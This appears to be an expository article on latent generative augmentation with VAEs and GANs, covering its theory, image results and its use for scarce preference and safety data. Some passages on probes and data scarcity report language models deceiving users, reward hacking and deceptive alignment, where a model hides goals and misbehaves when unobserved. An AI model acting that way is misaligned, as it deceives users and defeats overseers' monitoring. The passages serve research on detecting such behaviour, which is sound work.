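# Latent generative augmentation in image, medical and tabular learning, and its lessons for scarce preference and safety data

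## What is latent generative augmentation, and which alignment data are scarce?

Latent generative augmentation enlarges a small training set with synthetic examples. A practitioner fits a generative model to the real examples, picks new points in the model's latent space (the lower-dimensional space of codes from which the model produces examples), and decodes those points into synthetic examples to add to the training set. Researchers have tried this for about a decade on photographs, medical scans and tables. Since 2025 they have also tried it on the data that developers use to align language models with human wishes. Some of this data is expensive or hard to find.

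### Ordinary augmentation and learned generators

Most image classifiers train on altered copies of their data. The practitioner flips a photograph of a dog, crops it or adds a little noise to the pixels, and keeps the label "dog", because a mirrored dog is still a dog. Choosing these changes relies on knowledge that is not in the data. A handwritten 6 becomes a 9 when rotated by half a turn, so a rotation that preserves the label "dog" would leave some digits with the wrong label.

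DeVries and Taylor (2017), in *Dataset Augmentation in Feature Space*, started from this dependence on expertise. One of their examples is detecting singing in audio recordings. Earlier researchers had tried adding noise, shifting pitch, stretching time, changing loudness, applying random frequency filters and blending recordings, and only the pitch shifts and the filters appeared to help. Little of that work carries over to hospital records or text, so someone has to design and test new transformations for each new kind of data.

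A learned generator replaces the hand-made list. Suppose a practitioner has 1,000 labelled examples. They fit the generator to these, draw 3,000 synthetic examples, label each one, and train the downstream model (the classifier or other model they ultimately want) on all 4,000. The augmentation factor k is the size of the enlarged set divided by the size of the real one, which here is 4. The fair comparison is with a real-only baseline, which is the same downstream model trained on only the real examples and tuned with equal care.

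This procedure doesn't require anyone to know which transformations are safe, but it also means nobody has checked that a synthetic example still matches its label. In ordinary augmentation, people use their judgement to choose transformations that preserve labels. Here, label preservation depends on how well the generator has captured the data.

### How a VAE and a GAN work

Most of the early work uses two families of generator, which the textbook *Generative Models* (Lu, 2026) treats as the cornerstones of latent-variable modelling. The first is the variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013). It consists of two neural networks, an encoder and a decoder.

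Take an example $x$, say an image. The encoder does not map $x$ to a single point. For each coordinate of the code it outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, which together describe a small Gaussian cloud of codes from which $x$ could have come. The training procedure draws one code from this cloud,

$$z = \mu + \sigma \odot \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I),$$

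where $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate, and the decoder turns $z$ into a reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Keeping the randomness in a separate variable $\varepsilon$ looks like bookkeeping, but it lets ordinary gradient descent adjust the encoder through the random step.

The loss for one example has two terms. In the weighted form that Tao, Du and Li (2025) use in *Limited Preference Data?*, it is

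$$L(x) = L_{\text{recon}}(x, \hat{x}) + \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid x) \,\|\, p(z)\big).$$

The reconstruction term penalises differences between $x$ and $\hat{x}$. The other term is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Here it compares the encoder's cloud $q(z \mid x)$ with a fixed prior $p(z)$, the standard Gaussian centred on zero. For Gaussian clouds it has the closed form

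$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_j \left( \mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \log \sigma_j^2 \right),$$

which is zero only when every mean is 0 and every standard deviation is 1. With $\beta = 1$ and a reconstruction term equal to the negative log-probability of $x$ given $z$, minimising the loss amounts to maximising a lower bound on the probability that the model assigns to the data. That is the objective Kingma and Welling derived.

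The reconstruction and KL terms conflict, and the weight $\beta$ sets the balance between them. If every cloud matched the prior exactly, the KL term would be zero, but the codes would carry no information about the examples. Shrinking the clouds to points would make reconstruction excellent but leave large gaps between them, and the decoder could produce anything from codes in those gaps because it was never trained on them. The KL term matters a good deal for augmentation because it packs the clouds together around the origin, so a code near or between real ones has a reasonable chance of decoding to something plausible.

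A generative adversarial network, or GAN, has no encoder. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, paired a generator $G$, which turns a random code $z$ into an example, with a discriminator $D$, which estimates the probability that an example is real. The two networks play a game over one quantity:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \Big\{ \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{real } x} \, \log D(x) \; + \; \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{synthetic } \tilde{x}} \, \log\big(1 - D(\tilde{x})\big) \Big\},$$

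where $\tilde{x} = G(z)$ is the example that the generator makes from a random code $z$.

The discriminator raises this quantity by giving real examples a probability near 1 and synthetic ones a probability near 0. The generator lowers it by producing examples that the discriminator scores as real. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police. Training alternates between one or a few steps for $D$ and one step for $G$. Early in training, the fakes are so poor that $D$ rejects them with near certainty and $G$ receives almost no gradient. The usual remedy is to train $G$ to maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead, which leaves the end point of the game unchanged.

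If the networks could represent any function, the game would have a single solution, in which $G$ reproduces the data distribution exactly and $D$ outputs ½ everywhere. Real training doesn't guarantee this solution. When $G$ trains too far ahead of $D$, it can map many different codes to the same output, a failure now called mode collapse.

Diffusion models, which Lu says underlie today's leading generative systems, learn to turn pure noise into an example by removing the noise in many small steps.

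### Four ways to draw a new example

After training a generator, the practitioner must choose which latent points to decode. The simplest method is to sample from the prior by drawing $z$ from $\mathcal{N}(0, I)$ and decoding it. The result isn't based on any particular real example, so it can fall anywhere in the distribution that the generator has learned. It also has no source example from which to copy a label, so the practitioner must fit a separate generator to each class or supply the class to the generator as an extra input.

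Adding noise to the code of a real example stays closer to home. If $c$ is the code, the new one is

$$c' = c + \gamma \, n,$$

where $n$ is Gaussian noise and $\gamma$ sets its scale. DeVries and Taylor matched the noise in each coordinate to the spread of that coordinate across the data set. The synthetic example takes its parent's label, and they warned that this may be wrong, since the perturbed code may no longer resemble the parent's class, or any known class.

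Interpolation uses two real examples of the same class, with codes $c_i$ and $c_j$, and picks a point on the line between them:

$$c' = c_i + \lambda (c_j - c_i), \qquad 0 < \lambda < 1.$$

This is the idea behind SMOTE, a much older method for tables. Extrapolation follows the same line the other way, away from the neighbour:

$$c' = c_i + \lambda (c_i - c_j), \qquad \lambda > 0.$$

With $c_i = (1, 2)$, $c_j = (3, 2)$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, interpolation gives $(2, 2)$ and extrapolation gives $(0, 2)$. Interpolation produces an example between its two parents, while extrapolation exaggerates whatever distinguishes the first parent from the second. Extrapolation adds variety, but the label is more likely to be wrong.

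The choice of method can decide whether augmentation helps. DeVries and Taylor compared several of these methods on 8,800 recordings of spoken Arabic digits, averaging over ten training runs. Their classifier had a test error of 1.36% when trained on real data alone. Adding noise lowered the error to 1.10% and extrapolating from nearby examples lowered it to 0.74%, but interpolating between nearby examples raised it to 1.57%. They attributed the difference to variety, because the interpolated examples were too similar to the existing training data. The ranking may not hold elsewhere, since this was a single, easy data set on which the error was already low.

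A VAE supports all four methods, but some other generators do not. DeVries and Taylor used a plain autoencoder with no KL term, so it had no prior to sample from. The original GAN can interpolate between two random codes, as Goodfellow and colleagues did to morph one handwritten digit into another, but it has no encoder to supply the code of a particular real image.

### Preference pairs, reward models and probes

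Much of what people want from a language model, such as a good poem or a clear explanation, has no correct answer to train towards. People can still compare answers, and Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* of a course on training from human feedback that judging two answers is far easier than writing a good one. Developers therefore collect preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$.

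A reward model turns these comparisons into scores. It is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number $r(x, y)$, and developers use it to choose the best of several candidate answers or to supply the reward when they train a language model by reinforcement learning. The link between scores and comparisons is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It sets the probability that a person prefers $y^+$ to $y^-$ at

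$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \operatorname{sigmoid}\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big), \qquad \operatorname{sigmoid}(m) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}.$$

The difference inside the brackets is the margin. Training minimises the average of $-\log \operatorname{sigmoid}(\text{margin})$ over the preference pairs, which is the Bradley–Terry loss. A margin of 0 corresponds to a 50% probability for the recorded preference and a loss of 0.69. A margin of 2 corresponds to an 88% probability and a loss of 0.13, while a margin of −2 gives a loss of 2.13. Adding 10 to the score of every response doesn't change the loss, because the loss depends only on differences between scores.

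Some reward models process the full text, while others are small networks that take only an embedding, the vector of numbers a language model uses to represent a prompt and response. Vectors suit a VAE well, and LENS, a method by Tao and colleagues, generates synthetic embeddings without producing any text. These embeddings must preserve the preference ordering, so that the synthetic preferred response is still better than the synthetic rejected one.

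A probe is also a small classifier, but it takes a language model's internal activations as input and predicts some property of what the model is doing, such as whether it is being honest. In the simplest version that Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) test in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, one layer of the language model supplies an activation vector for each token (a word or piece of a word), the probe averages these into one vector $\bar{a}$, and the score is $\theta^\top \bar{a}$ for a learned direction $\theta$. Developers want probes because a model that conceals its aims may produce output that looks harmless. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) cites earlier probes that detected strategic deception in a model of 70 billion parameters with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 means every deceptive example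 scores above every honest one.

### Two kinds of scarcity

A reward model needs preference pairs, and a probe needs examples of the behaviour it is meant to detect. Both kinds of data can be scarce, for different reasons.

Language models can write as many responses as anyone wants, but preference data are scarce because human judgements of those responses take money and time. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost at 1.30 to 1.55 dollars per human-labelled example, against about one cent for a helpfulness pair that one language model writes and another judges, a ratio of roughly 130 to 1. The human figure is an estimate of the labour cost of commissioning such data again, calculated by dividing the crowdworker bill of a 2022 project, at least 60,000 dollars, by the number of examples collected.

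Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) estimated a lower cost per label in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, at 0.10 to 0.70 dollars per annotated pair. Their annotators judged ready-made pairs and could use search engines and language models, and some were unpaid co-authors. Speed limited the project more than cost did. Fewer than 20 trained people produced 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for about nine months, or roughly 100,000 in all. Commercial purchases are larger. Lambert gives about 500,000 dollars as a typical contract for human data and adds that buyers discard much of the first batches while they work out what they want.

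The resulting data sets vary widely in size. MultiPref, a public set of human preferences, has 10,461 comparisons, according to *ResponseRank* (2025). *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) describes a reward model fine-tuned on 150,000 manually labelled examples, each with three responses to rank. Liu and colleagues assembled 40 million pairs and trained on 26 million of them, but humans fully verified fewer than 500,000 pairs.

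In 2026, preference pairs based on careful human judgement are scarce, particularly for anyone with a small budget, but preference pairs in general are not. Experiments usually simulate this scarcity. Tao and colleagues, for instance, kept 1,000 pairs from much larger public sets. Any augmentation method also has to compete with cheap machine-labelled pairs. Banerjee and colleagues found that these did at least as well as human-labelled pairs at every budget where they trained on both, although the gains flattened out after a few hundred dollars.

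Examples of unsafe behaviour are scarce because trained models seldom produce them. Tyagi and Heimersheim suggest that safety training may have worked, or that the model may be deceptively aligned. A deceptively aligned model behaves well while hiding other goals, and shows the dangerous behaviour only rarely or when it expects to escape notice. They are mainly concerned with preparing for this second possibility, in which a monitor might have to learn from one to three verified examples.

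In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. One category, "calculator hacking", is a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in a way its developers did not intend. It occurred in 35.2 of every 100,000 turns with GPT-5.4. At that rate, an auditor would have to grade about 2.8 million turns to collect 1,000 examples.

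Testing usually misses rarer behaviours. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, consider a harm that occurs once in a million rollouts (complete runs of the model). A test of 100,000 rollouts would miss it nine times out of ten, yet it is almost certain to appear after release. Jones, Tong and colleagues similarly point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) that a model may look safe in a small trial and still reveal dangerous information once it handles billions of requests.

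A larger budget helps much less when bad behaviour is rare. At Banerjee and colleagues' rate, another thousand dollars buys about 770 more human preference examples, each with a preferred and a rejected response. The same money spent on grading ordinary traffic buys almost nothing but examples of good behaviour. Rarity also limits the generator, since a VAE can learn something about how responses vary when trained on a thousand pairs, but very little when trained on three verified cases of deception.

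How rare a behaviour is depends on the setting. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026) consists of software-engineering tasks written to draw out deception, and all seven models tested showed some. GPT-5.5 misled the user in 2.5% of tasks with conflicting requirements and went along with the user in 44.17% of tasks where the user openly pursued a deceptive aim. The corresponding rates for Claude Opus 4.8 were 3.33% and 0%. A developer can therefore produce positive examples of some kinds of misconduct quite easily. But a probe trained on these staged cases might not recognise unprompted deception, because the staged cases may share features, such as the wording of the task, that real ones lack.

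## How can samples from a model fitted to the data add anything to the data?

A VAE trained on 1,000 examples can generate a million synthetic ones, but all the information in them comes from the original 1,000 and the choices of the people who built the VAE, so it isn't obvious why adding them should improve a classifier. In *Beyond Privacy*, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2023) are hopeful about synthetic data in general but sceptical about this use. They argue that a generator, unlike a hand-picked transformation such as flipping, adds no prior knowledge, usually needs a lot of data, and may model that data imperfectly. But they also cite several studies in which augmentation improved the downstream model.

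### The information objection

Information theory turns this doubt into a theorem. Let $\theta$ be whatever we want to learn about the world, such as a population mean or the rule that links images to labels. Let $D$ be the real data and $S$ the synthetic data. The world influences $S$ only through $D$, so the steps form a chain:

$$\theta \to D \to \text{generator} \to S.$$

The data processing inequality states that no step in such a chain can add information about its starting point:

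$$I(\theta; S) \le I(\theta; D).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Pooling $D$ and $S$ doesn't help either, because together they carry no more information about $\theta$ than $D$ alone.

*Uncertainties associated with GAN-generated datasets in high energy physics* (Matchev, Roman and Shyamsundar, 2020) applied this argument to particle physics. Simulating collisions is slow, so physicists had hoped to simulate a small sample, train a GAN on it and generate the rest quickly. Matchev and colleagues proved that the extra events cannot help to distinguish one physical theory from another, even if the GAN reproduces its training data perfectly. They compare this to a grainy CCTV image that could show either of two people. Software can turn it into a clear picture of one of them, but it cannot reveal which one was there.

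Dale, Rodu and Baiocchi (2026), in *Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge*, proved a similar result for Fisher information, which measures how precisely data determine a parameter $\theta$. Once the real sample is fixed, the probability of drawing a particular synthetic set depends on the fitted generator and not on $\theta$. This probability therefore adds only a constant to the log-likelihood, which differentiation removes. They compare this to the bootstrap, in which statisticians resample their own data with replacement. Drawing more bootstrap samples doesn't shrink the standard error of the original estimate.

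### Ten real points and ninety synthetic ones

Suppose we want the mean of a population with variance $\sigma^2$, and we have 10 real points. Their average $\bar{x}$ has variance $\sigma^2/10$, or $0.100\,\sigma^2$. We now fit a Gaussian to the 10 points and draw 90 synthetic points from it. The synthetic average is $\bar{x} + e$, where $e$ is fresh sampling noise with an average variance of $\sigma^2/90$. Pooling all 100 points gives

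$$\frac{10\,\bar{x} + 90\,(\bar{x} + e)}{100} = \bar{x} + 0.9\,e,$$

and the variance of this estimate is

$$0.100\,\sigma^2 + 0.81 \times \frac{\sigma^2}{90} = 0.109\,\sigma^2.$$

The synthetic points make the estimate slightly worse, while 100 real points would have cut the variance to $0.010\,\sigma^2$. Drawing many more synthetic points averages out $e$, but only brings the variance back to $0.100\,\sigma^2$.

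An analyst who treated all 100 points as independent would report a variance of about $0.010\,\sigma^2$, roughly a tenth of the true figure. Their 95% confidence interval would contain the true mean less than half the time.

The synthetic points are independent only given the real sample. If the real sample's average is 0.3 too high, the generator draws every synthetic point from a distribution centred 0.3 too high, and a second generator fitted to those points would inherit the error. Over repeated experiments, any two synthetic points have a small correlation, about 0.09, and averaging can't remove the error they share. *Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models* (2026) describes the same limit for simulated trajectories, where extra samples remove the sampling noise but not the generator's bias or the uncertainty from its finite training set.

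### Where a real gain can come from

The objection assumes that no outside information enters the process and that the analyst already makes the best possible use of the real data. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) calls a process "information-closed" when it meets the first condition. Matchev and colleagues explicitly assume the second in their theorem, where the analyst may use any technique. In practice, augmentation often breaks one of these conditions.

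A generator pretrained on a large image collection carries information that a small training set lacks. This can produce a real gain, but the gain may be due to the pretraining data itself. Kua and Song (2026), in *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*, cite earlier work in which real images retrieved from the pretraining collection worked as well as or better than synthetic ones.

Other classes can also supply knowledge. A generator trained on 100 breeds of dog might learn how pose and lighting change a photograph, then apply those changes to a breed with only five photographs. This works only if the breeds vary in the same way. Dale and colleagues note that a person who judges generated examples also adds new information to the data set.

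A fitted model can add a true assumption to the data. This doesn't improve the estimate in the Gaussian example because the average already makes full use of the data. But suppose we want to know how often a value exceeds a threshold two standard deviations above the true mean. For a Gaussian population, the answer is 2.3%. With 10 points, counting gives an estimate of zero about four times in five. Calculating the frequency from the fitted Gaussian is better because it uses the fact that the population is Gaussian. In large samples, it is as accurate as counting with about 2.5 times as many real points.

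Counting points in a huge synthetic sample would give the same answer as the fitted curve. The gain comes from the assumption that the population is Gaussian, and if its tails are heavier than that, no number of synthetic points will correct the estimate. This doesn't contradict Matchev and colleagues, because an analyst free to use any technique could have used the curve directly.

A neural network makes weaker assumptions, chiefly that the distribution is smooth. Butter, Diefenbacher and colleagues (2020), in *GANplifying Event Samples*, measured how much such assumptions help. They trained a GAN on 100 points drawn from a distribution with two humps, divided the axis into intervals of equal probability, and checked how closely the share of generated points in each interval matched that probability. A sample of 10,000 generated points was as accurate as 150 to 500 real ones, depending on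 the number of intervals. The correct formula, fitted to the same 100 points, was as accurate as about 300 to nearly 1,000 real points.

The value of each extra synthetic point falls quickly. *Modern Machine Learning for LHC Physicists* (2022) reports that in this experiment the first 100 generated points carry about as much information as 100 real ones, but the next 900 add only about as much as another 100. The distributions were smooth toy examples, and Butter and colleagues had designed their GAN to avoid losing a peak. In a two-dimensional version, the GAN helped most where the training points were dense, which is discouraging for anyone who wants more examples of something rare.

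Another assumption that may be true is that the data have low dimension. An image has thousands of pixels, but photographs of faces may differ in far fewer ways. Van Breugel and van der Schaar suggest that a generator can learn this simpler structure and so describe the data well even in regions that look almost empty in pixel space. Without such structure, learning a distribution is very hard. *When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?* (Ma, Lyu and Zhang, 2026) gives a typical error of order $n^{-1/p}$ for a generator that learns from $n$ examples with $p$ features. With only 10 features, halving the error would take about 1,000 times as much data.

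**Regularisation.** A flexible classifier can memorise a small training set and then do badly on new examples. Synthetic points make memorising harder, much as adding noise to the inputs does. Shidani, Farghly and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Real Data*, made this precise for kernel regression, a method that fits a smooth function $f$ to $N$ real points. In their version, training minimises

$$\frac{1-\lambda}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \big(y_n - f(x_n)\big)^2 + \lambda \, \| f - g \|^2,$$

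where $g$ is the function that the synthetic data follow and $\lambda$ sets their weight. If $g$ is zero everywhere, this is ordinary ridge regression, which steadies a fit by pulling it towards zero. Synthetic data pull the fit towards the generator's function instead, which helps if $g$ is closer to the truth than zero is.

The information objection does not rule out gains from regularisation, because ordinary training does not extract everything from a data set. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) makes the more general point that a learner with limited computing power can gain from data that has merely been transformed. Classical information theory does not account for this gain because it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power.

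Kua and Song tested generators trained only on the classifier's own training set, so outside knowledge could not explain any gain. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, the network ConvNeXt-V2 reached 41.9% accuracy with real data alone and 66.4% with eight synthetic images for every real one ($k = 9$). ResNet-18 started at 76.7% and never got above 77.1% with any of the generators. This fits a limit they derive, that the gain cannot exceed the real-only classifier's excess risk, which is the gap between its error and that of the best classifier in its family.

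The larger training sets also meant more training steps, which may explain part of the large gain for ConvNeXt-V2. Conventional augmentation with the same number of steps matched most of the largest gains in the study. A practitioner who wants only regularisation may therefore not need a generator.

### Sampling error against generator bias

Many of the theoretical results share one basic form. With $N$ real examples and augmentation factor $k$, the error of the downstream model is at most about

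$$\frac{a}{\sqrt{k}} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,B,$$

where $a$ is the sampling error with real data alone and $B$ is the error caused by differences between the generator and reality. More synthetic data shrink the first term. They also increase the second, because synthetic examples make up a growing share, $(k-1)/k$, of the training set. Ma and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for AUROC, and Tao and colleagues derive one for LENS.

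If $a = 0.10$ and $B = 0.08$, the bound is 0.100 with no synthetic data, rises to 0.111 at $k = 2$, and is still 0.104 at $k = 10$. It then falls towards 0.08 as $k$ grows. So in this formula the best choice is always either no synthetic data or as much as possible, depending on whether $B$ is larger or smaller than $a$. Shidani and colleagues noticed this flaw in the traditional analysis, which does not match experimental results.

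In their own version, with the weight $\lambda$, error follows a U-shaped curve, falling and then rising as synthetic data get more weight. They saw the same shape in tests on photographs and brain scans. In their kernel model, the best number of synthetic points grows roughly as $N^{3/4}$, so the best ratio of synthetic to real data falls as the real set grows. Noisier real labels and a more accurate generator both raise this ratio. The calculation treats the generator as fixed, but in practice the generator also improves with $N$.

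The simple formula is also weak because its first term counts synthetic points as if they were independent draws. Ma and colleagues assume that the real and synthetic data are independent, and suggest fitting the generator on one part of the real data and training the classifier on the rest. This leaves less real data for each, which is a problem when data are scarce. Even then, the generator's error remains and is counted in $B$. In the Gaussian example, the generator's mean is off by exactly as much as the real average, so $B$ is as large as $a$ and adding synthetic points doesn't help at any $k$.

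Adding synthetic examples of a rare class changes both the number of examples and the balance between classes, and Ma and colleagues separate these two effects. They prove that if the classifier's family contains the correct ranking of examples, real data alone already achieve the best possible rate of improvement for AUROC. Otherwise, the new balance can correct some ranking errors, provided the synthetic examples are accurate enough.

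### The bound of Zheng and colleagues

Zheng, Wu and Li (2023), in *Toward Understanding Generative Data Augmentation*, address the dependence between real and synthetic points. They assume that the $m_S$ real examples are independent draws from the true distribution $\mathcal{D}$. The $m_G$ synthetic examples come from the fitted distribution $\mathcal{D}_G(S)$ and are independent only once the real set $S$ is fixed. They also assume that the loss never exceeds $M$ and that the learning algorithm is uniformly stable, which means that replacing one of its $m$ training examples changes the loss on any example by at most $\beta_m$.

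With $m_T = m_S + m_G$, they prove that with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the generalisation error is at most a constant times

$$
\begin{aligned}
&\frac{m_G}{m_T}\, M\, d_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\mathcal{D}, \mathcal{D}_G(S)\big) \\
&+ \frac{M(\sqrt{m_S} + \sqrt{m_G}) + m_S \sqrt{m_G}\,\beta_{m_T}}{m_T} \sqrt{\log\tfrac{1}{\delta}} \\
&+ \frac{\beta_{m_T}(m_S \log m_S + m_G \log m_G) + M\, m_S \log m_S \,\mathcal{T}}{m_T} \log\tfrac{1}{\delta}.
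\end{aligned}
$$

The top line is the generator bias, with weight $m_G/m_T = (k-1)/k$. Here $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The other lines cover sampling error and the sensitivity of the learning algorithm. $\mathcal{T}$ accounts for dependence by measuring how much the distribution of the whole synthetic set can change when one real example changes, so a generator that relies heavily on single examples gets a worse guarantee.

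Adding synthetic data can shrink the lower two lines of the bound but not the top one. By this measure, augmentation speeds up learning only if the generator approaches the truth faster than the classifier's ordinary error shrinks. That error usually shrinks at a rate of about $1/\sqrt{m_S}$. Zheng and colleagues found that GANs do not meet this condition. With GAN samples, their guarantee improves only at a rate of about $(\log m_S / m_S)^{1/4}$, so augmentation may do harm when real data is plentiful. They still expect a worthwhile improvement when the real set is small and the classifier overfits badly.

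"Generalisation error" here means the gap between a model's loss on its training set and its loss on new data. In a simulation by Zheng and colleagues with 10 real points in up to 100 dimensions, synthetic data greatly narrowed this gap. But the classifier in that simulation is an average of its training points, so synthetic draws add noise to it exactly as they did to the mean above. The gap narrows because the training loss is no longer misleadingly low, while predictions on new data get no better.

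Kua and Song extended the bound to excess risk, which does track performance on new data. Their bound still includes the distance term, and they estimated a minimum value for it by looking for classifiers whose error rates on real and generated images differed most. On CIFAR-10, a similar set with 10 categories, this minimum was 0.77 for a VAE and at most 0.10 for three diffusion-type generators, whose samples helped more than the VAE's.

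The distance grew when the generators had less training data. For one diffusion model on CIFAR-100, the minimum distance rose from 0.17 with the full training set to 0.50 with a fifth of it, although training was also shorter with the smaller set. So when data are scarce, the classifier has more room to improve, but the generator is also worse.

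## Where did latent augmentation help in natural images?

Researchers have tested latent augmentation on images since 2017, first with small autoencoders and GANs and later with large diffusion models. The largest gains came when a classifier had only a few real images per class and the generator had learned from many images of other classes. The gains were small when there was plenty of real data, and adding too many synthetic images often made the classifier worse.

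### Extrapolation in feature space

DeVries and Taylor ran several experiments, including the spoken-digit one in which extrapolation nearly halved the error. They gave every classifier the same number of training steps with and without synthetic examples, so longer training can't explain their gains. On recordings of 95 signs from Australian Sign Language, extrapolation lowered the error from 1.53% to 1.21%. Interpolation raised it to 1.87%, and noise, which had helped with the digits, raised it to 1.67%. These differences are not much larger than the uncertainty in the error rates. DeVries and Taylor suggest that noise hurt here because a random step is more likely to land in the wrong class when there are 95 classes than when there are 10.

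"Dataset Augmentation in Feature Space" fed each image to the autoencoder one row of pixels at a time and trained a small classifier on the resulting codes. Extrapolation lowered the error from 1.09% to 0.95% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and from 30.65% to 29.24% on CIFAR-10. But an error of about 30% is very high for CIFAR-10. Wide ResNet, an ordinary image network, had an error of 8.59% on the original images without any augmentation.

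DeVries and Taylor then decoded the extrapolated codes into images and added these to the training set of a Wide ResNet. This time extrapolation raised the error, from 7.33% with conventional augmentation (shifting and mirroring) to 8.80%. To find out why, they passed the real images through the autoencoder. That alone raised the error to 13.60%, and adding the extrapolated images then lowered it to 12.00%. So the new codes contained useful variety, but decoding them lost too much detail for the images to help when added to real ones.

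Extrapolation isn't always the best choice, even in feature space. In tests on artificial data, it helped only when the boundary between classes was complicated. When the boundary was simple, it did harm, and interpolation helped.

Latent augmentation may also be less likely to bring large gains on photographs, because people already know many safe ways to transform them. The survey *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022) cites experiments by Wong and colleagues suggesting that transforming the raw data, where possible, is better than augmenting in feature space alone.

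### Borrowing variation from other classes

Antoniou, Storkey and Edwards (2017), in *Data Augmentation Generative Adversarial Networks*, built DAGAN, a GAN that learns how images vary within classes with many examples and applies this to classes with few. Its generator compresses a real image into a code, combines the code with a random vector, and decodes the result into a new image. Its discriminator is trained to distinguish real pairs, which are two images of the same class, from fake pairs, which are a real image and the generator's variation on it. Including the original image in the fake pair discourages the generator from copying it. The networks do not receive class labels, so the generator has to learn kinds of variation that many classes share.

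Antoniou and colleagues trained DAGAN on 1,200 characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets, and used it to augment about 200 others. They also applied the Omniglot model to EMNIST, a set of handwritten letters and digits. They trained another DAGAN on photographs of faces, where the classifier had to identify the person. The classifiers in the table below used conventional augmentation in both conditions.

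| Data set | Real images per class | Accuracy, real only | Accuracy with DAGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot | 5 | 69.0% | 82.1% |
| Omniglot | 10 | 79.4% | 86.2% |
| Omniglot | 15 | 82.0% | 87.4% |
| EMNIST | 15 | 73.9% | 76.1% |
| EMNIST | 100 | 83.8% | 84.8% |
| VGG-Face | 5 | 4.5% | 12.6% |
| VGG-Face | 15 | 39.3% | 42.9% |
| VGG-Face | 25 | 58.0% | 58.5% |

On Omniglot, training with DAGAN on five real images per class worked about as well as training without it on 15. The benefit shrank with more real images, and on faces it had almost disappeared at 25 per class. With 15 real images per class, DAGAN added more than 5 points on Omniglot but only about 2 on EMNIST, perhaps because the generator was trained on a different dataset.

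Antoniou and colleagues tried between one and ten synthetic images per real one and chose the best number using separate validation classes. They also gave the classifier a label marking each image as real or synthetic, so that it could learn to give the synthetic ones less weight. They describe this step as crucial.

The Delta-encoder works on embeddings and never produces an image. Schwartz, Karlinsky and colleagues (2018), in *Delta-encoder*, began with vectors of 2,048 numbers from a pretrained image network. Take two examples of the same class, $X$ and $Y$. The encoder receives both and outputs a short code $Z$, and the decoder has to rebuild $X$ from $Y$ and $Z$:

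$$Z = E(X, Y), \qquad \hat{X} = D(Z, Y).$$

Since $Z$ has only 16 numbers, it can't fully describe $X$. The decoder has to get most of its information from $Y$, which leaves $Z$ to describe the difference between the two examples. To augment a new class with one real example $Y^{u}$, the method takes $Z$ from a pair in a class with many examples and computes $D(Z, Y^{u})$. Schwartz and colleagues generated 1,024 such vectors per class and trained a linear classifier on them.

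Schwartz and colleagues tested the Delta-encoder on *mini*ImageNet, a standard benchmark for learning from few examples, where the classifier had to choose between five new classes. With one real image per class, the Delta-encoder reached 59.9% accuracy. A nearest-neighbour classifier without synthetic examples reached 44.1% with one real image per class and 55.1% with five, so they concluded that their synthetic examples may be worth more than four additional real ones. That conclusion depends on which classifier is used for comparison. Their results table also includes Prototypical Networks, which assigns an image to the class with the nearest average embedding and reached 68.2% with five real images per class and no synthesis.

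A simpler version of the method skips the encoder and adds the difference $X - Y$ to the new example. Averaged over four other data sets, it reached 75.2% with one real image per class, compared with 84.3% for the full Delta-encoder. So a fixed shift in the embedding space transfers less well to new classes than a learned change that can depend on the example.

### Images that look good but teach badly

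By 2019, the best GANs produced nearly photorealistic pictures of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. In *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, Ravuri and Vinyals (2019) tested whether a classifier could learn from such pictures. They replaced each of ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training images with a synthetic image of the same class and trained a standard network (ResNet-50) on the synthetic images. They called the network's accuracy on real photographs the Classification Accuracy Score (CAS).

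A classifier trained on real images scored 73.1%. One trained on images from BigGAN-deep, a leading GAN, scored 42.7%, and one trained on images from VQ-VAE-2, a relative of the VAE, scored 54.8%. The classifier trained on GAN images misclassified every test photograph of balloons, paddlewheels, pencil sharpeners and spatulas.

The usual quality measures had ranked the two generators in the opposite order. One of them, the Inception Score, is high when a pretrained classifier labels each image with confidence and the labels vary across the set. It does not measure variety within a class, and neither does a person who judges pictures one at a time. BigGAN-deep can raise its score by drawing codes only from near the centre of the prior, which makes the pictures cleaner but less varied. At the most restrictive setting, its images scored 339, slightly higher than the 332 of real photographs,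 but a classifier trained on them was right only 5.1% of the time.

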